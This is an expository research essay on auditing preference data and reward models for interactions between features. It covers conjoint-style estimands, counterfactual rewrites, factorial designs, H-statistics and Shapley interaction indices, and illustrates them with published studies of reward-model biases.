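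The usual summary of such data is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, define it for a level $\ell$ of attribute $j$, compared with a reference level $\ell_0$, as

$$\text{AMCE}(\ell)=\mathbb{E}\big[\bar Y(\ell,A_{-j})-\bar Y(\ell_0,A_{-j})\big].$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the chance that people choose a profile over a random opponent, and $A_{-j}$ is the profile's other attributes. The formula averages over these attributes, so the AMCE is a main effect, measured in choice probabilities.

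If people had the $0.4ab$ bias and all four kinds of answer were equally common, each kind would have the following chance of beating a random opponent.

| | No citation | Citation | Effect of a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | 40.5% | 59.5% | +19 points |
| **Hesitant** | 59.5% | 40.5% | −19 points |
| **Average** | 50% | 50% | 0 (the AMCE) |

Randomisation solves the problem of correlated features, but opposing effects can still cancel in the average. Molitor and colleagues prove that when attributes are independent, the coefficients of a simple linear regression equal the average marginal component effects (AMCEs) even if the attributes interact. A regression can therefore estimate the AMCEs correctly without revealing an interaction. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) similarly notes that a narrow confidence interval around zero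 shows that an attribute has a weak marginal effect, but its total influence may still be strong. The paper therefore proposes testing whether an attribute matters at all.

The conditional AMCE is an attribute's AMCE computed only among profiles with a given value of another attribute. It shows where the attribute matters, and *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes it as a way to test for interactions. In the table, the conditional AMCE is +19 points for confident answers and −19 for hesitant ones.

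Egami and Imai introduced a measure of the interaction itself in 2019, the average marginal interaction effect, or AMIE. It is the effect of changing two attributes together, minus the AMCE of each change:

$$\text{AMIE}(\ell,m)=\mathbb{E}\big[\bar Y(\ell,m,A_{\text{rest}})-\bar Y(\ell_0,m_0,A_{\text{rest}})\big]-\text{AMCE}(\ell)-\text{AMCE}(m).$$

With independent attributes, this equals $f_{ab}(\ell,m)-f_{ab}(\ell_0,m_0)$, where $f_{ab}$ is the pair term of the functional ANOVA for choice probabilities. If the reference is a hesitant answer without a citation, a confident answer without a citation has an AMIE of −19 points, because its chance of winning is 19 points lower and the AMCEs explain none of the drop. A confident answer with a citation has an AMIE of zero, because it wins as often as the reference. A different reference would shift all the AMIEs by the same amount, so the 19-point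 gap between these two would not change.

To apply this to preference pairs, treat each answer as a profile and its features as attributes. A researcher could instruct a language model to write answers with randomly assigned combinations of tone and citations, then ask people to choose between them. The difference in win rates between answers with and without citations would estimate the AMCE, and the win rates of the four combinations would give the AMIE. (Neither equals $\gamma$, which measures scores, and even purely additive scores can produce a small interaction in choice probabilities.)

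The prompt needs separate treatment because it is the same for both answers. In *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments*, Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025) discuss the equivalent problem in surveys, where question wording may vary between pairs but not within them. Such a context variable has no AMCE, so they argue that existing interaction measures like the AMIE don't carry over. They instead train a neural network to predict choices, use it to estimate an attribute's effect overall and with the context switched off, and take the difference. They compare this with several existing methods, one of which allows an interaction only if at least one of its variables has a main effect. That rule helps when data are scarce, but it excludes pure interactions.

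Interactions with context occur in real surveys. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI. On average, people preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology firms. But respondents in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation, and on questions about AI at work, respondents pooled across countries had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg could see these differences because they had separate results for each country and area of use. An auditor of preference data would likewise need to know which groups of prompts or labelers to separate.

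### People's priorities and the answers they reward

In the immigration experiment, country of origin had little effect on average, except for Iraq. But Goplerud and colleagues found a more prejudiced group of respondents who appeared to discriminate against immigrants from non-European countries. This is an interaction between a profile and the person judging it, and the same can happen when people judge a language model's answers.

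Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested whether people who say that a quality matters to them also reward it more. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 participants first rated the importance of several qualities, such as factuality and safety. The participants then wrote prompts, received answers from up to four language models, and rated each answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers and compares only answers to the same prompt, so a participant's general generosity cancels out. The weight of feature $k$ in person $i$'s ratings is

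$$\beta_k+\gamma_kS_{ik},$$

where $S_{ik}$ is the priority that the person gave to the matching quality. A positive $\gamma_k$ means that people who care more about the quality reward the feature more.

Chen and colleagues first measured each of seven qualities by a property of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. The average interaction between participants' priorities and these measures was 0.09 rating points (standard error 0.08), indistinguishable from zero. They then replaced the text measures with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer. In a regression with both kinds of measure, the average interaction was 0.85 (standard error 0.23) for opinions and 0.00 (0.09) for text. The effect disappeared when they paired priorities with opinions about the wrong quality. The text measures did not detect the interaction, probably because most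 of them were poor proxies. The number of cautionary phrases, for example, had almost no relation to how safe people thought an answer was.

The study also tests interactions between prompts and answers. The estimates below are in rating points per standard deviation of the answer's feature. Estimates for prompt length are also per standard deviation of prompt length.

| Feature of the answer | Average weight (standard error) | Feature of the prompt | Change in weight (standard error) |
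|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 (0.31) | Controversial topic | +1.68 (0.41) |
| Length | 5.56 (0.31) | Longer prompt | +1.38 (0.18) |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 (0.19) | Controversial topic | −1.43 (0.39) |
| Refusal language | −2.14 (0.20) | Controversial topic | +1.18 (0.42) |
| Cautionary phrases | 0.05 (0.16) | Longer prompt | +0.49 (0.16) |

Most of these interactions change the strength of an effect that an audit of single features would find anyway. Cautionary phrases are the exception. Their weight averages almost zero but rises with prompt length, so people seem to like caution slightly in answers to long prompts and dislike it slightly in answers to short ones. This looks like a near-pure interaction in human ratings. The effect is small, however, and comes from one of 15 tests that were not in Chen and colleagues' original plan. Multiplying its p-value of 0.002 by 15, a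 strict correction, still gives 0.03, so the effect is probably not a fluke, but somebody should try to replicate it.

Participants also differed in how they valued length. The average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across people, both in units of a person's typical variation in ratings. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people penalise length even though the average person rewards it. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight.

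Chen and colleagues predicted choices with both a linear logistic regression on pairs and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and can therefore learn interactions. To avoid the problem with the order of answers, they trained the boosting model on every pair in both orders. Its accuracy was 0.76 percentage points higher than the linear model's (95% interval 0.43 to 1.10). For comparison, a simple model of ratings reached 65.8%. Some of the boosting model's gain may come from curved effects of single features, such as a preference for medium length, and limiting each tree to one feature would show how much.

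A small average gain of 0.76 points over all pairs can come from a strong bias in a few of them. On pairs that are otherwise unpredictable, knowing about a score difference of 0.8 raises accuracy from 50% to 69%. If such a bias affected 4% of pairs, knowing about it would raise overall accuracy by about 0.76 points.

### Rules that combine features

These regressions test only the combinations that a researcher has thought of. Automated methods can find more features, but they often still examine them one at a time. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), for instance, extracts features from inside a reward model and sorts them by whether they correlate positively or negatively with human preferences. A feature that people like in technical answers and dislike in casual ones could have a correlation near zero.

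In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had the language model GPT-4o propose patterns as short Python expressions that are either true or false of a text. They kept a pattern only if it was associated with the label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. Most of their work concerns text classifiers, but they also applied the search to the six subsets of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

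Many of the patterns were single features. In one subset, answers of more than 300 words had about six times the odds of being the rejected answer. But some patterns were combinations. The strongest pattern in the safety subset was a refusal phrase in response to a prompt about personal information, with an odds ratio of 161 in favour of the chosen answer. In another subset, one-word answers to prompts that start with "Name" were more likely to be chosen. In a third subset, which tests precise instruction following, none of 95 candidate patterns passed.

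Ravuru and Srivastava tested whether each combination of features predicts the preference label, but not whether it predicts better than its parts do. If refusals were three times as likely to win on every kind of safety prompt, the combined rule would have a high odds ratio even without an interaction. Testing for an interaction requires computing the odds ratio of a refusal separately for prompts that involve personal information and for those that don't, then comparing the two. Their list gives an odds ratio of 7.33 for apologies and refusals in general, compared with 161 for the combined rule. The gap may reflect an interaction, but the lists of phrases may differ, and an odds ratio as high as 161 rests on very few counterexamples. Even if the interaction is real, it would be a sensible preference and not a bias, because people usually want responses that decline to reveal personal information.

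A rule's form can also make an interaction look harder to detect than it is. For MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, UNMASK found a rule that is true when exactly one of the two sentences contains a word like "never" or "nothing", which is the same checkerboard pattern as $0.4ab$. But such words are rare enough that "exactly one" means nearly the same as "at least one", and an analysis of single features would largely pick that up.

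The MNLI results also show that models may not rely on a strong pattern in the data. The rule with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. When Ravuru and Srivastava edited this pattern out of the text, neither of the two classifiers they had trained met their criterion for relying on it. They did not run this test on a reward model, so their RewardBench 2 patterns describe only the data.

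Their method could in principle find a pure interaction, because "confident with a citation" could be associated with the label even if neither confidence nor citations are on their own. But that rule has to be proposed first, and GPT-4o's instructions specified "one conceptual pattern per entry". This allows several conditions only if they describe a single phenomenon, which discourages the unexpected combinations an auditor would most like to find.

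### What observational data cannot show

In most preference datasets, the features were not assigned at random. Suppose a stronger language model wrote most of the confident answers with citations, and its answers were more accurate. A regression could then find a positive $\gamma$ even if labelers cared only about accuracy. Including tone and citations as separate terms doesn't help, because accuracy is associated with their combination. The researcher would have to measure accuracy and anything else that accompanies the combination.

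Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that the estimated effect of length depends on which answers are compared. In the first round of each conversation, participants compared answers from different language models, and a one standard deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, even after adjusting for the model. In later rounds, they compared two answers from the same model, and the difference fell to 1.84 points. Later rounds differ in other ways too, so confounding may not explain the whole drop. Still, length is easy to measure and its main effect changed by a factor of three, so interactions estimated from the same data deserve at least as much caution.

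Some combinations may also be too rare to study. If a dataset has almost no hesitant answers with citations, the regression can only extrapolate their value from the other three kinds of answer, and the result depends on the assumed formula. More data of the same sort will fill this gap only slowly, but a researcher can fill it immediately by writing the missing answers.

Nor can choices alone settle whether an interaction is a bias, or whether a reward model trained on them has learned it.

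## Evidence from controlled rewrites of answers

An auditor who can query a reward model can create useful comparisons instead of looking for them in a dataset. For example, the auditor can have a language model add a citation to an existing answer, then score both versions. The two versions are called a counterfactual pair because they differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. Most audits of this kind change one feature at a time and average the results, so they measure main effects. Scoring four versions of each answer instead of two is enough to measure an interaction between two features.

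### An automated search for biases

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a bias towards an attribute $A$ as

$$\text{bias}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim U}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[r(x,y^i_{A=1})-r(x,y^i_{A=0})\big].$$

Here $U$ is a set of prompts on one topic, and $y^i_{A=1}$ and $y^i_{A=0}$ are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute. They count $A$ as a bias if this average is positive but a judge prefers the version with the attribute in fewer than half of the pairs. They use the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge because human judgements are expensive.

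They search for such attributes in five steps:

1. They write 20 topics, such as requests for medical advice, and have a language model generate prompts on each.
2. They sample answers from six open language models and score them with the reward model. Another language model sees several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes attributes that are more common among the high-scoring ones. Merging similar proposals leaves up to 64 candidates per topic.
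3. A language model rewrites answers to add each candidate attribute. The reward model and the judge compare the versions, and the search keeps up to 16 candidates that the reward model likes most and the judge likes least.
4. A language model proposes four variations on each survivor, and the testing starts again, for five rounds in total.
5. The finalists face new prompts and three rewriting models from different companies. Wang and colleagues keep those with a significantly positive effect on the score and a significantly negative verdict from the judge, then remove duplicates and harmless attributes by hand.

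They ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The search produced 17 candidate biases from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of them passed a final test on unseen prompts. Among the strange ones, putting three spaces between words in answers about politics raised the score by 1.0 to 1.3 points, depending on the rewriter, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 2% of the time.

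The formula gives a main effect within a topic. Suppose that the reward is $\alpha a+\beta b+\gamma ab+\eta ua$, where $u$ is a feature that all prompts on a topic share. The measured bias towards $a$ is then

$$2\big(\alpha+\eta u+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[b]\big).$$

Comparing topics can therefore reveal $\eta$, an interaction between prompt and answer. But $\gamma$, an interaction between attributes of the answer, can still cancel out. In the balanced $0.4ab$ example, neither attribute would pass the final test.

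The compound attribute "confident with a citation" would survive, because adding it to a random answer raises the score by 0.4 on average. But someone has to propose it first, and the instructions in step 2 call for "atomic" features. Still, one of the ten confirmed biases is a compound, a short quotation from a named official without a citation. Wang and colleagues tested it as a unit, so we can't tell whether the missing citation matters.

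### Effects that change with the topic

Before the search, they measured the effects of seven kinds of formatting on two sets of prompts. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, presenting the answer as a list changed the score by only 0.02 points on average (95% interval ±0.14). On 64 requests for how-to guides, it raised the score by 2.30 points (±0.28). An auditor with only the broad set would have concluded that lists don't affect the model's scores. If how-to requests made up 10% of that set and lists raised their scores by the same 2.30 points, lists would have to lower scores on the other prompts by about 0.23 points to produce an average of 0.02.

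Lists suit instructions, so this interaction may be good judgement and not a bias. It's much harder to defend triple spaces. Wang and colleagues tested them on all 20 topics, with 240 comparisons for each. These are nine of the results:

| Topic of the prompt | Effect of triple spaces on the score (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | +2.37 (±0.24) |
| The model's own consciousness | +2.31 (±0.22) |
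| Political events or figures | +1.39 (±0.31) |
| Medical advice | +1.09 (±0.31) |
| How-to guide | +0.25 (±0.31) |
| Meaning of a dream | −0.67 (±0.37) |
| Python debugging | −2.20 (±0.25) |
| Short explanation of a scientific concept | −2.34 (±0.37) |
| Workplace email | −3.68 (±0.43) |

The effect is clearly positive on 11 topics, clearly negative on 7 and uncertain on 2. Its typical size is about 1.6 points, but the average over the 20 topics is only 0.07, with a margin of error of about 0.07. An audit that pooled the topics equally would have found almost nothing. This is a near-pure interaction between prompt and answer in a leading reward model, and the positive half of it is plainly a bias. (The negative half is correct, since nobody wants triple spaces in an email.)

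The near-zero average depends on the mix of topics, which Wang and colleagues chose by hand. We also don't know which feature of the prompts matters. The researchers observe that the bias usually appears when a conversational prompt calls for plain text, but the effect is strongly negative for a short scientific explanation, which is also plain text.

Their recall test doesn't show whether the search would find interactions within an answer. They added a constant bonus to a reward model's scores for answers with one of three attributes: an opening like "Sure", section headings, or a list. They subtracted the same amount from the scores that stood in for the judge's. They then added random noise to both sets of scores and checked whether step 2 of the search proposed the attribute. The search succeeded most often when the attribute was neither very rare nor very common. It could succeed even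 when the noise was much larger than the bonus, which suggests that the language model proposed attributes partly because they stood out in the text.

Each injected bias was a main effect, meaning the same bonus for one attribute wherever it appeared. A harder test would add the bonus to answers with both a list and an affirmative opening, or with neither, and subtract it from answers with only one. If each attribute appeared in half the answers, independently of the other, neither would have an average effect, so guessing that lists matter would not be enough to find the bias.

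### Exaggerating five features

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five features in advance: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Across all five, the reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of the length pairs. That percentage could come from a weak preference for longer answers on nearly all prompts, or from strong preferences for longer answers on some prompts and shorter answers on others.

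They also tested different features on different prompts. The sycophancy pairs all answer users who state an opinion, while the vagueness pairs answer research questions about language processing. This is reasonable, since a response can only flatter an opinion the user has stated, but it means the results can't show how one feature's effect varies by topic.

To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on pairs in which only the losing answer had the unwanted feature. Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The team attributes these increases to overcorrection. If the original bias is an interaction, this retraining, like the correction for tone described earlier, could also make it worse for some answers. Measuring conflicts separately for each type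 of prompt would show whether this happened.

### Adding a feature to one answer and removing it from another

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scores one answer above another. Each explanation names a behaviour, such as giving the solution step by step. They then edited both answers. If the explanation is right, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score.

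If the score were a sum of separate effects and the edits were perfect, these two tests would always agree, because the rest of the answer wouldn't matter. In practice they often disagree. With the best explainer for the reward model FsfairX, adding the behaviour had the expected effect in 65% of cases, removing it in 59%, and both in 48%. So 27% of the behaviours had the expected effect in only one of the two answers.

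Some of these disagreements must come from the edits. In one example, the question is how many legs a MacBook has, and the lower-scoring answer is four. Adding a description of the MacBook's physical structure raised that answer's score by 5.7 points, while removing the description from the correct answer lowered its score by only 0.7. Describing the MacBook's flat base probably also corrects the wrong answer, and the reward model should reward that correction.

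He and colleagues use the test to train the explainer. They treat behaviours that pass both halves as good explanations and pair them with behaviours that don't. This makes the explanations more reliable, but it also trains the explainer to avoid behaviours whose effect depends on the rest of the answer.

Their list of suspected biases in another model, RM-Mistral-7B, still contains a hint of an interaction, because it includes both more definitive wording and added statements of uncertainty. The model may reward confidence in some answers and caution in others, or it may reward the precise percentages in the statements of uncertainty rather than the caution itself. Scoring both edits on the same answers, with and without the percentages, would help to decide between these explanations.

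For an attribute that occurs naturally in some answers, a related sign is a gap between its effect on answers that already have it and its effect on answers that don't. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) estimate these two effects separately in *RATE* and warn that they can differ substantially. In the earlier example, 90% of confident answers have citations, compared with 30% of hesitant ones. With the $0.4ab$ reward, the effect of a confident tone is +0.64 among the confident answers and −0.32 among the hesitant ones. The two effects would be equal for a purely additive reward, so a gap suggests that something else in the answer or the prompt changes the effect.

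### Four versions of one answer

Testing a suspected pair directly takes four versions of each answer. Let $r_{11}$ be the score of a confident version with a citation, $r_{10}$ a confident version without one, $r_{01}$ a hesitant version with one, and $r_{00}$ a hesitant version without one. The interaction is

$$r_{11}-r_{10}-r_{01}+r_{00},$$

which in the $0.4ab$ example is $0.4-(-0.4)-(-0.4)+0.4=1.6$. This contrast is the difference of differences again.

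As in preference pairs, any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels, and so does the separate contribution of every other feature the versions share. Unlike a main effect, the contrast doesn't depend on how common citations are in the audit. If only two features interact, the contrast is 1.6 whether 50% or 80% of natural answers have citations.

The average contrast over many answers can still cancel if a third feature reverses it. For example, confident answers with citations might gain on technical prompts and lose on casual ones. An auditor should therefore look at the individual contrasts as well as their average. (Shapley-type interaction scores extend the idea by averaging such contrasts over many settings of the other features.)

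*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, is an early factorial test, meaning one that varies several factors together, in this case substance and style. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives a grid of nine comparisons per prompt. The benchmark contains about 1,330 prompts, according to *AdaJudge* (2026), a paper on reward model design that uses it.

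RM-Bench summarises the grid in three accuracy figures. "Easy" covers comparisons where the correct answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" covers those where the styles match, and "hard" covers those where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model in the usual way from the language model Qwen3-4B. It was right in 91.3% of easy comparisons, 74.4% of normal ones and 41.3% of hard ones. The 50-point gap between easy and hard shows how strongly style affects the reward model's choices.

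The grid can also reveal an interaction between style and substance. If a style added the same amount to the scores of correct and incorrect answers, the reward model would rank the two answers in the same order in all three same-style comparisons for a prompt. If the model is more accurate when both answers are concise than when both use Markdown, style and substance interact. Normal accuracy hides this difference by averaging over the three comparisons, but anyone with the full grid can recover it.

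The grid can't show whether length and Markdown interact, because it lacks one of the four versions needed to test this, the concise version with Markdown. Adding that version would require two more rewrites per prompt, one of the correct answer and one of the incorrect answer.

### Spread as a warning sign

The four-version contrast only works for a pair that the auditor already suspects. The spread of changes in an ordinary single-attribute audit can show that a feature has *some* partner. For independent features that take the values −1 and +1 equally often, switching feature $a$ from −1 to +1 changes the score by

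$$\Delta_a=2\sum_{S\ni a} w_S\prod_{i\in S,\,i\neq a}x_i,$$

so that

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_a]=2w_a,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta_a)=4\sum_{S\ni a,\;|S|\ge 2}w_S^2.$$

The average contains only the main effect, while the variance contains every interaction that involves $a$, whatever its order. These interactions cannot cancel out because their coefficients are squared. In the $0.4ab$ example, the changes of +0.8 and −0.8 have a standard deviation of 0.8 when half of the answers have citations, and still 0.64 when 80% do.

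The intervals published with average score changes sometimes imply a large spread. The list edit changed Skywork-V2-8B's scores on broad prompts by an average of only 0.02 points, but the interval of ±0.14 implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of at least 1.6 points, so the edit clearly affected individual scores.

Spread can come from inconsistent rewriting as well as from interactions. A rewriter may add one citation to some answers and five to others, shorten some answers by accident, or invent a source in one and find a real one in another. The reward model itself normally adds no randomness, since it gives the same text the same score each time.

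To separate these causes, an auditor can have two different models make the same edit to each answer and compare the resulting changes in reward. A real interaction makes the two sets of changes correlate, even if each rewriter also introduces its own accidental differences. Suppose each rewriter adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the changes in the $0.4ab$ example. The variance of each rewriter's changes is then 1.64, but the covariance between the rewriters is 0.64, which is the part due to the interaction. Wang and colleagues found positive correlations between the changes produced by each pair of their three rewriters, so part of the spread comes from the prompts and answers, unless the rewriters tend to make the same unintended edits.

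To find the partner feature, the auditor can then fit a regression or a small decision tree that predicts the change in reward from other features of the prompt and the answer. In the example, tone would perfectly separate the positive changes from the negative ones. If no measured feature separates them, a language model can read answers from the two groups and suggest what distinguishes them. Geneticists have a formal method for the earlier step of detecting an interaction, the marginal epistasis test, which checks whether a variant interacts with any other.

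DynaCF, the training method of Liu and colleagues, neutralises the formatting, wordiness or tone of the preferred answer in each preference pair and measures the absolute change in its lead over the other answer. The reward model learns less from pairs whose lead changes a lot or reverses. Because changes in opposite directions don't cancel out, the method would register a pure interaction. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, it raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for the Qwen3-4B model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for a larger one. But it doesn't identify what the features interact with, and some of the gain surely comes from reducing ordinary main effects.

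### Designs for many features

Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 versions of an answer. Testing each pair of features separately would require 45 comparisons of four versions each, and a correction for running so many tests. Statisticians instead use fractional factorial designs, which select a subset of the versions so that every score helps estimate many effects.

A badly chosen subset can attribute an interaction to the wrong feature. Suppose an auditor wants to test tone, citations and lists with only four of the eight versions, and picks these:

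| Tone | Citation | List | Score under the $0.4ab$ reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Yes | Yes | +0.4 |
| Confident | No | No | −0.4 |
| Hesitant | Yes | No | −0.4 |
| Hesitant | No | Yes | +0.4 |

Each feature is present in half of the versions, and each pair of features is balanced. Lists have no effect on the score, but the versions with lists score 0.8 higher than those without. In this subset, a list is present exactly when $ab=1$, so no analysis can distinguish the effect of lists from the interaction between $a$ and $b$, a problem called aliasing. The auditor would report a bias towards lists, and a developer who removed it would leave the interaction in place.

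A larger subset avoids this. With five features, one such subset is the 16 of 32 versions that have an odd number of features present. Every single-feature effect is aliased only with an interaction of four features, and every pair only with an interaction of three. If those larger interactions are negligible, 16 scores are enough to estimate the constant, the five main effects and all ten pairs. With ten features, a suitably chosen 128 of the 1,024 versions are enough to estimate the constant, the ten main effects and all 45 pairs under the same assumption.

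Software testers face a similar problem, because some programs fail only under a particular combination of settings. They use covering arrays, which are sets of tests that include every combination of values for any two settings. For ten yes-or-no features, six versions of an answer are enough to cover every pair. The first version has none of the features. Each feature appears in three of the other five versions, and there are ten ways to choose three from five, so each feature can have a different set. Any two of these sets overlap, and neither contains the other, so for any two features, at least one version has both and others have each one without the other.

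Six scores aren't enough to estimate 45 interactions, however. Covering arrays work well in software because a single test can reveal a crash, but a change of 0.8 in a reward score is harder to recognize from one test. For reward models, covering arrays are more useful in an initial search for large failures. A judge compares the versions, and the auditor looks for any that the reward model ranks absurdly high. A fractional factorial design can then measure the suspected interactions.

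### Side effects of rewriting

All these methods depend on a rewrite changing only what the auditor asked for. Reber and colleagues show how badly this can fail. They added typos to film reviews that start with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite reviews to add or remove an initial vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. In one case, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when the review no longer started with a vowel. Comparing originals with rewrites therefore made an initial vowel seem to lower scores, when the cause was the typos.

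Reber and colleagues correct for this by having a model change the attribute, then having the same model change it back, and comparing the two rewritten versions. Both versions have clean spelling, and the estimated effect of an initial vowel stayed near zero however many typos the researchers had added. On real reward models, the corrected effect of length was much smaller than a raw comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such raw comparisons. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

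But their proof that the method works assumes that the accidental changes don't interact with the attribute, though it allows interactions with features that the rewriter leaves alone. Suppose that the rewriter adds a citation every time it changes the tone. After two rewrites, both versions have citations, and under the $0.4ab$ reward the measured effect of tone is +0.8. In the original answers, half of which had no citation, the average effect was zero. The estimate is therefore right for the rewritten answers but wrong for the original answers, which the auditor set out to study.

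Other teams try to prevent side effects or filter them out:

- Wang and colleagues ask for minimal edits and use three rewriters. A language model rated at least 95% of each rewriter's edits 9 or 10 out of 10, yet the rewriters sometimes disagreed wildly. For long, multi-sentence bullet points in answers about TikTok ideas, the estimated effect was +6.37 with one rewriter and +0.27 with another.
- He and colleagues first locate the passages that show the behaviour, then edit only those where possible. This raised the average quality rating of removals from 7.97 to 9.32 out of 10, while additions were already good.
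- Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, injected twelve biases separately, starting from 500 pairs of answers for each. A second language model then discarded pairs in which the rewrite had changed which answer was really better.
- DynaCF replaces the language model with simple rules, and in mathematics and code it rejects any edit that alters the numbers.

The four-version contrast is less vulnerable to side effects than a main effect. Suppose that making an answer confident also shortens it, and that the reward model gives short answers lower scores. This penalty lowers both $r_{11}$ and $r_{10}$, which have opposite signs in the contrast, so it cancels. A side effect of adding citations cancels in the same way between $r_{11}$ and $r_{01}$. Each side effect cancels only if it changes both scores by the same amount.

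A side effect that occurs in only one of the four versions doesn't cancel out when the versions are compared. For example, a rewriter that adds a source to a hesitant answer may also delete "I'm not sure", which makes the answer too confident to be labeled hesitant. The auditor can check for this by having another model rate tone, length and accuracy in all four versions, without telling it which edits were intended.

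## Interaction scores computed by querying the model

The four-version contrast measures the interaction between two features while the rest of the answer stays fixed. If an auditor tracks ten yes-or-no features, the other eight can take 256 combinations of values, so each pair has 256 contrasts, which may differ. An interaction score summarises a pair's contrasts in one number. Calculating it requires only the reward model's outputs for chosen inputs, not access to its weights.

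### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced the H-statistic, which compares the joint effect of two features with the sum of their separate effects. It is built on partial dependence, the average score when an auditor sets the features in a group $S$ to given values and leaves the others as they occur in the data:

$$F_S(x_S)=\mathbb{E}_{x_{\setminus S}}\big[r(x_S,x_{\setminus S})\big].$$

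After shifting each of these functions to an average of zero, the statistic for features $j$ and $k$ over $N$ answers is

$$H_{jk}^2=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})-F_j(x_{ij})-F_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_{jk}(x_{ij},x_{ik})^2}.$$

$H^2$ is the share of the joint effect's variance that the separate effects don't explain. In the balanced $0.4ab$ example, $F_a$ and $F_b$ are zero everywhere, so the numerator equals the denominator and $H$ is 1, its usual maximum.

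But $H$ would also be 1 for a reward of $0.004ab$, where the interaction is too small to matter. It falls to 0.32 for a reward of $1.2a+0.4ab$, even though the interaction is still $0.4ab$. *REPID* (2022) shows that this happens because main effects cancel in the numerator of $H$ but remain in the denominator.

This makes $H$ unstable when main effects are near zero, which is the case that matters most for pure interactions. If the two features don't interact either, $H$ is one small random number divided by another. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) shows this with a random forest fitted to 1,000 simulated observations. Several irrelevant variables appeared to interact, and most of these false interactions disappeared when the numerator was used without the division. For a reward model, the square root of the average numerator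 is also easier to interpret, because it is in units of score. In the example, this square root is 0.4, a quarter of the four-version contrast.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) lists further problems: $H$ can exceed 1, it varies when researchers compute it on a random subsample, and there is no agreed threshold for a strong interaction. Friedman and Popescu's own solution is to compare $H$ with its values on artificial datasets that contain no interactions. They fit a model with main effects only, use it to generate new outcomes, refit the full model to those outcomes and recompute $H$. In a simulation with 5,000 observations and 100 variables, ten such datasets were enough to identify the two interactions they had built in, one among three variables and one between a separate pair.

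Applying this procedure to a reward model would mean retraining it on every artificial dataset. An auditor does not need to do that, because the procedure tests whether an interaction exists in the process that produced the data, and the auditor wants to know what the trained model does. An interaction the model learned by accident still affects its scores. An ordinary standard error over the tested answers is enough for the auditor's purpose.

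### Shapley values and interaction indices

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the $n$ features of an answer. Let $v(T)$ be the score when the answer keeps its features in the set $T$ and a baseline supplies the rest. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big],$$

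where $N$ is now the set of all features. This is the average change in the score from adding the feature, taken over every order in which one could add the features. SHAP is a popular method for estimating these values.

The baseline is a hesitant answer without a citation, which scores +0.4. Adding a confident tone first lowers the score to −0.4, while adding it after the citation raises the score from −0.4 to +0.4. The Shapley value weights the two orders equally, so it is 0 for both the confident tone and the citation.

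The Shapley interaction index replaces the change from one feature with the contrast for a pair:

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T),$$

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T).$$

With only two features, $T$ is always empty and the index is simply the four-version contrast, 1.6.

With more features, the index depends on how the contrasts are weighted. The Shapley index gives the same total weight to each possible number of other features present, while the Banzhaf index gives the same weight to each combination of them. For a pair among ten features, the contrast with the other eight absent gets a weight of 1/9 in the Shapley index and 1/256 in the Banzhaf index. The Banzhaf index of a pair is exactly four times the coefficient $w_{ij}$ of the two features' product in the expansion of the score.

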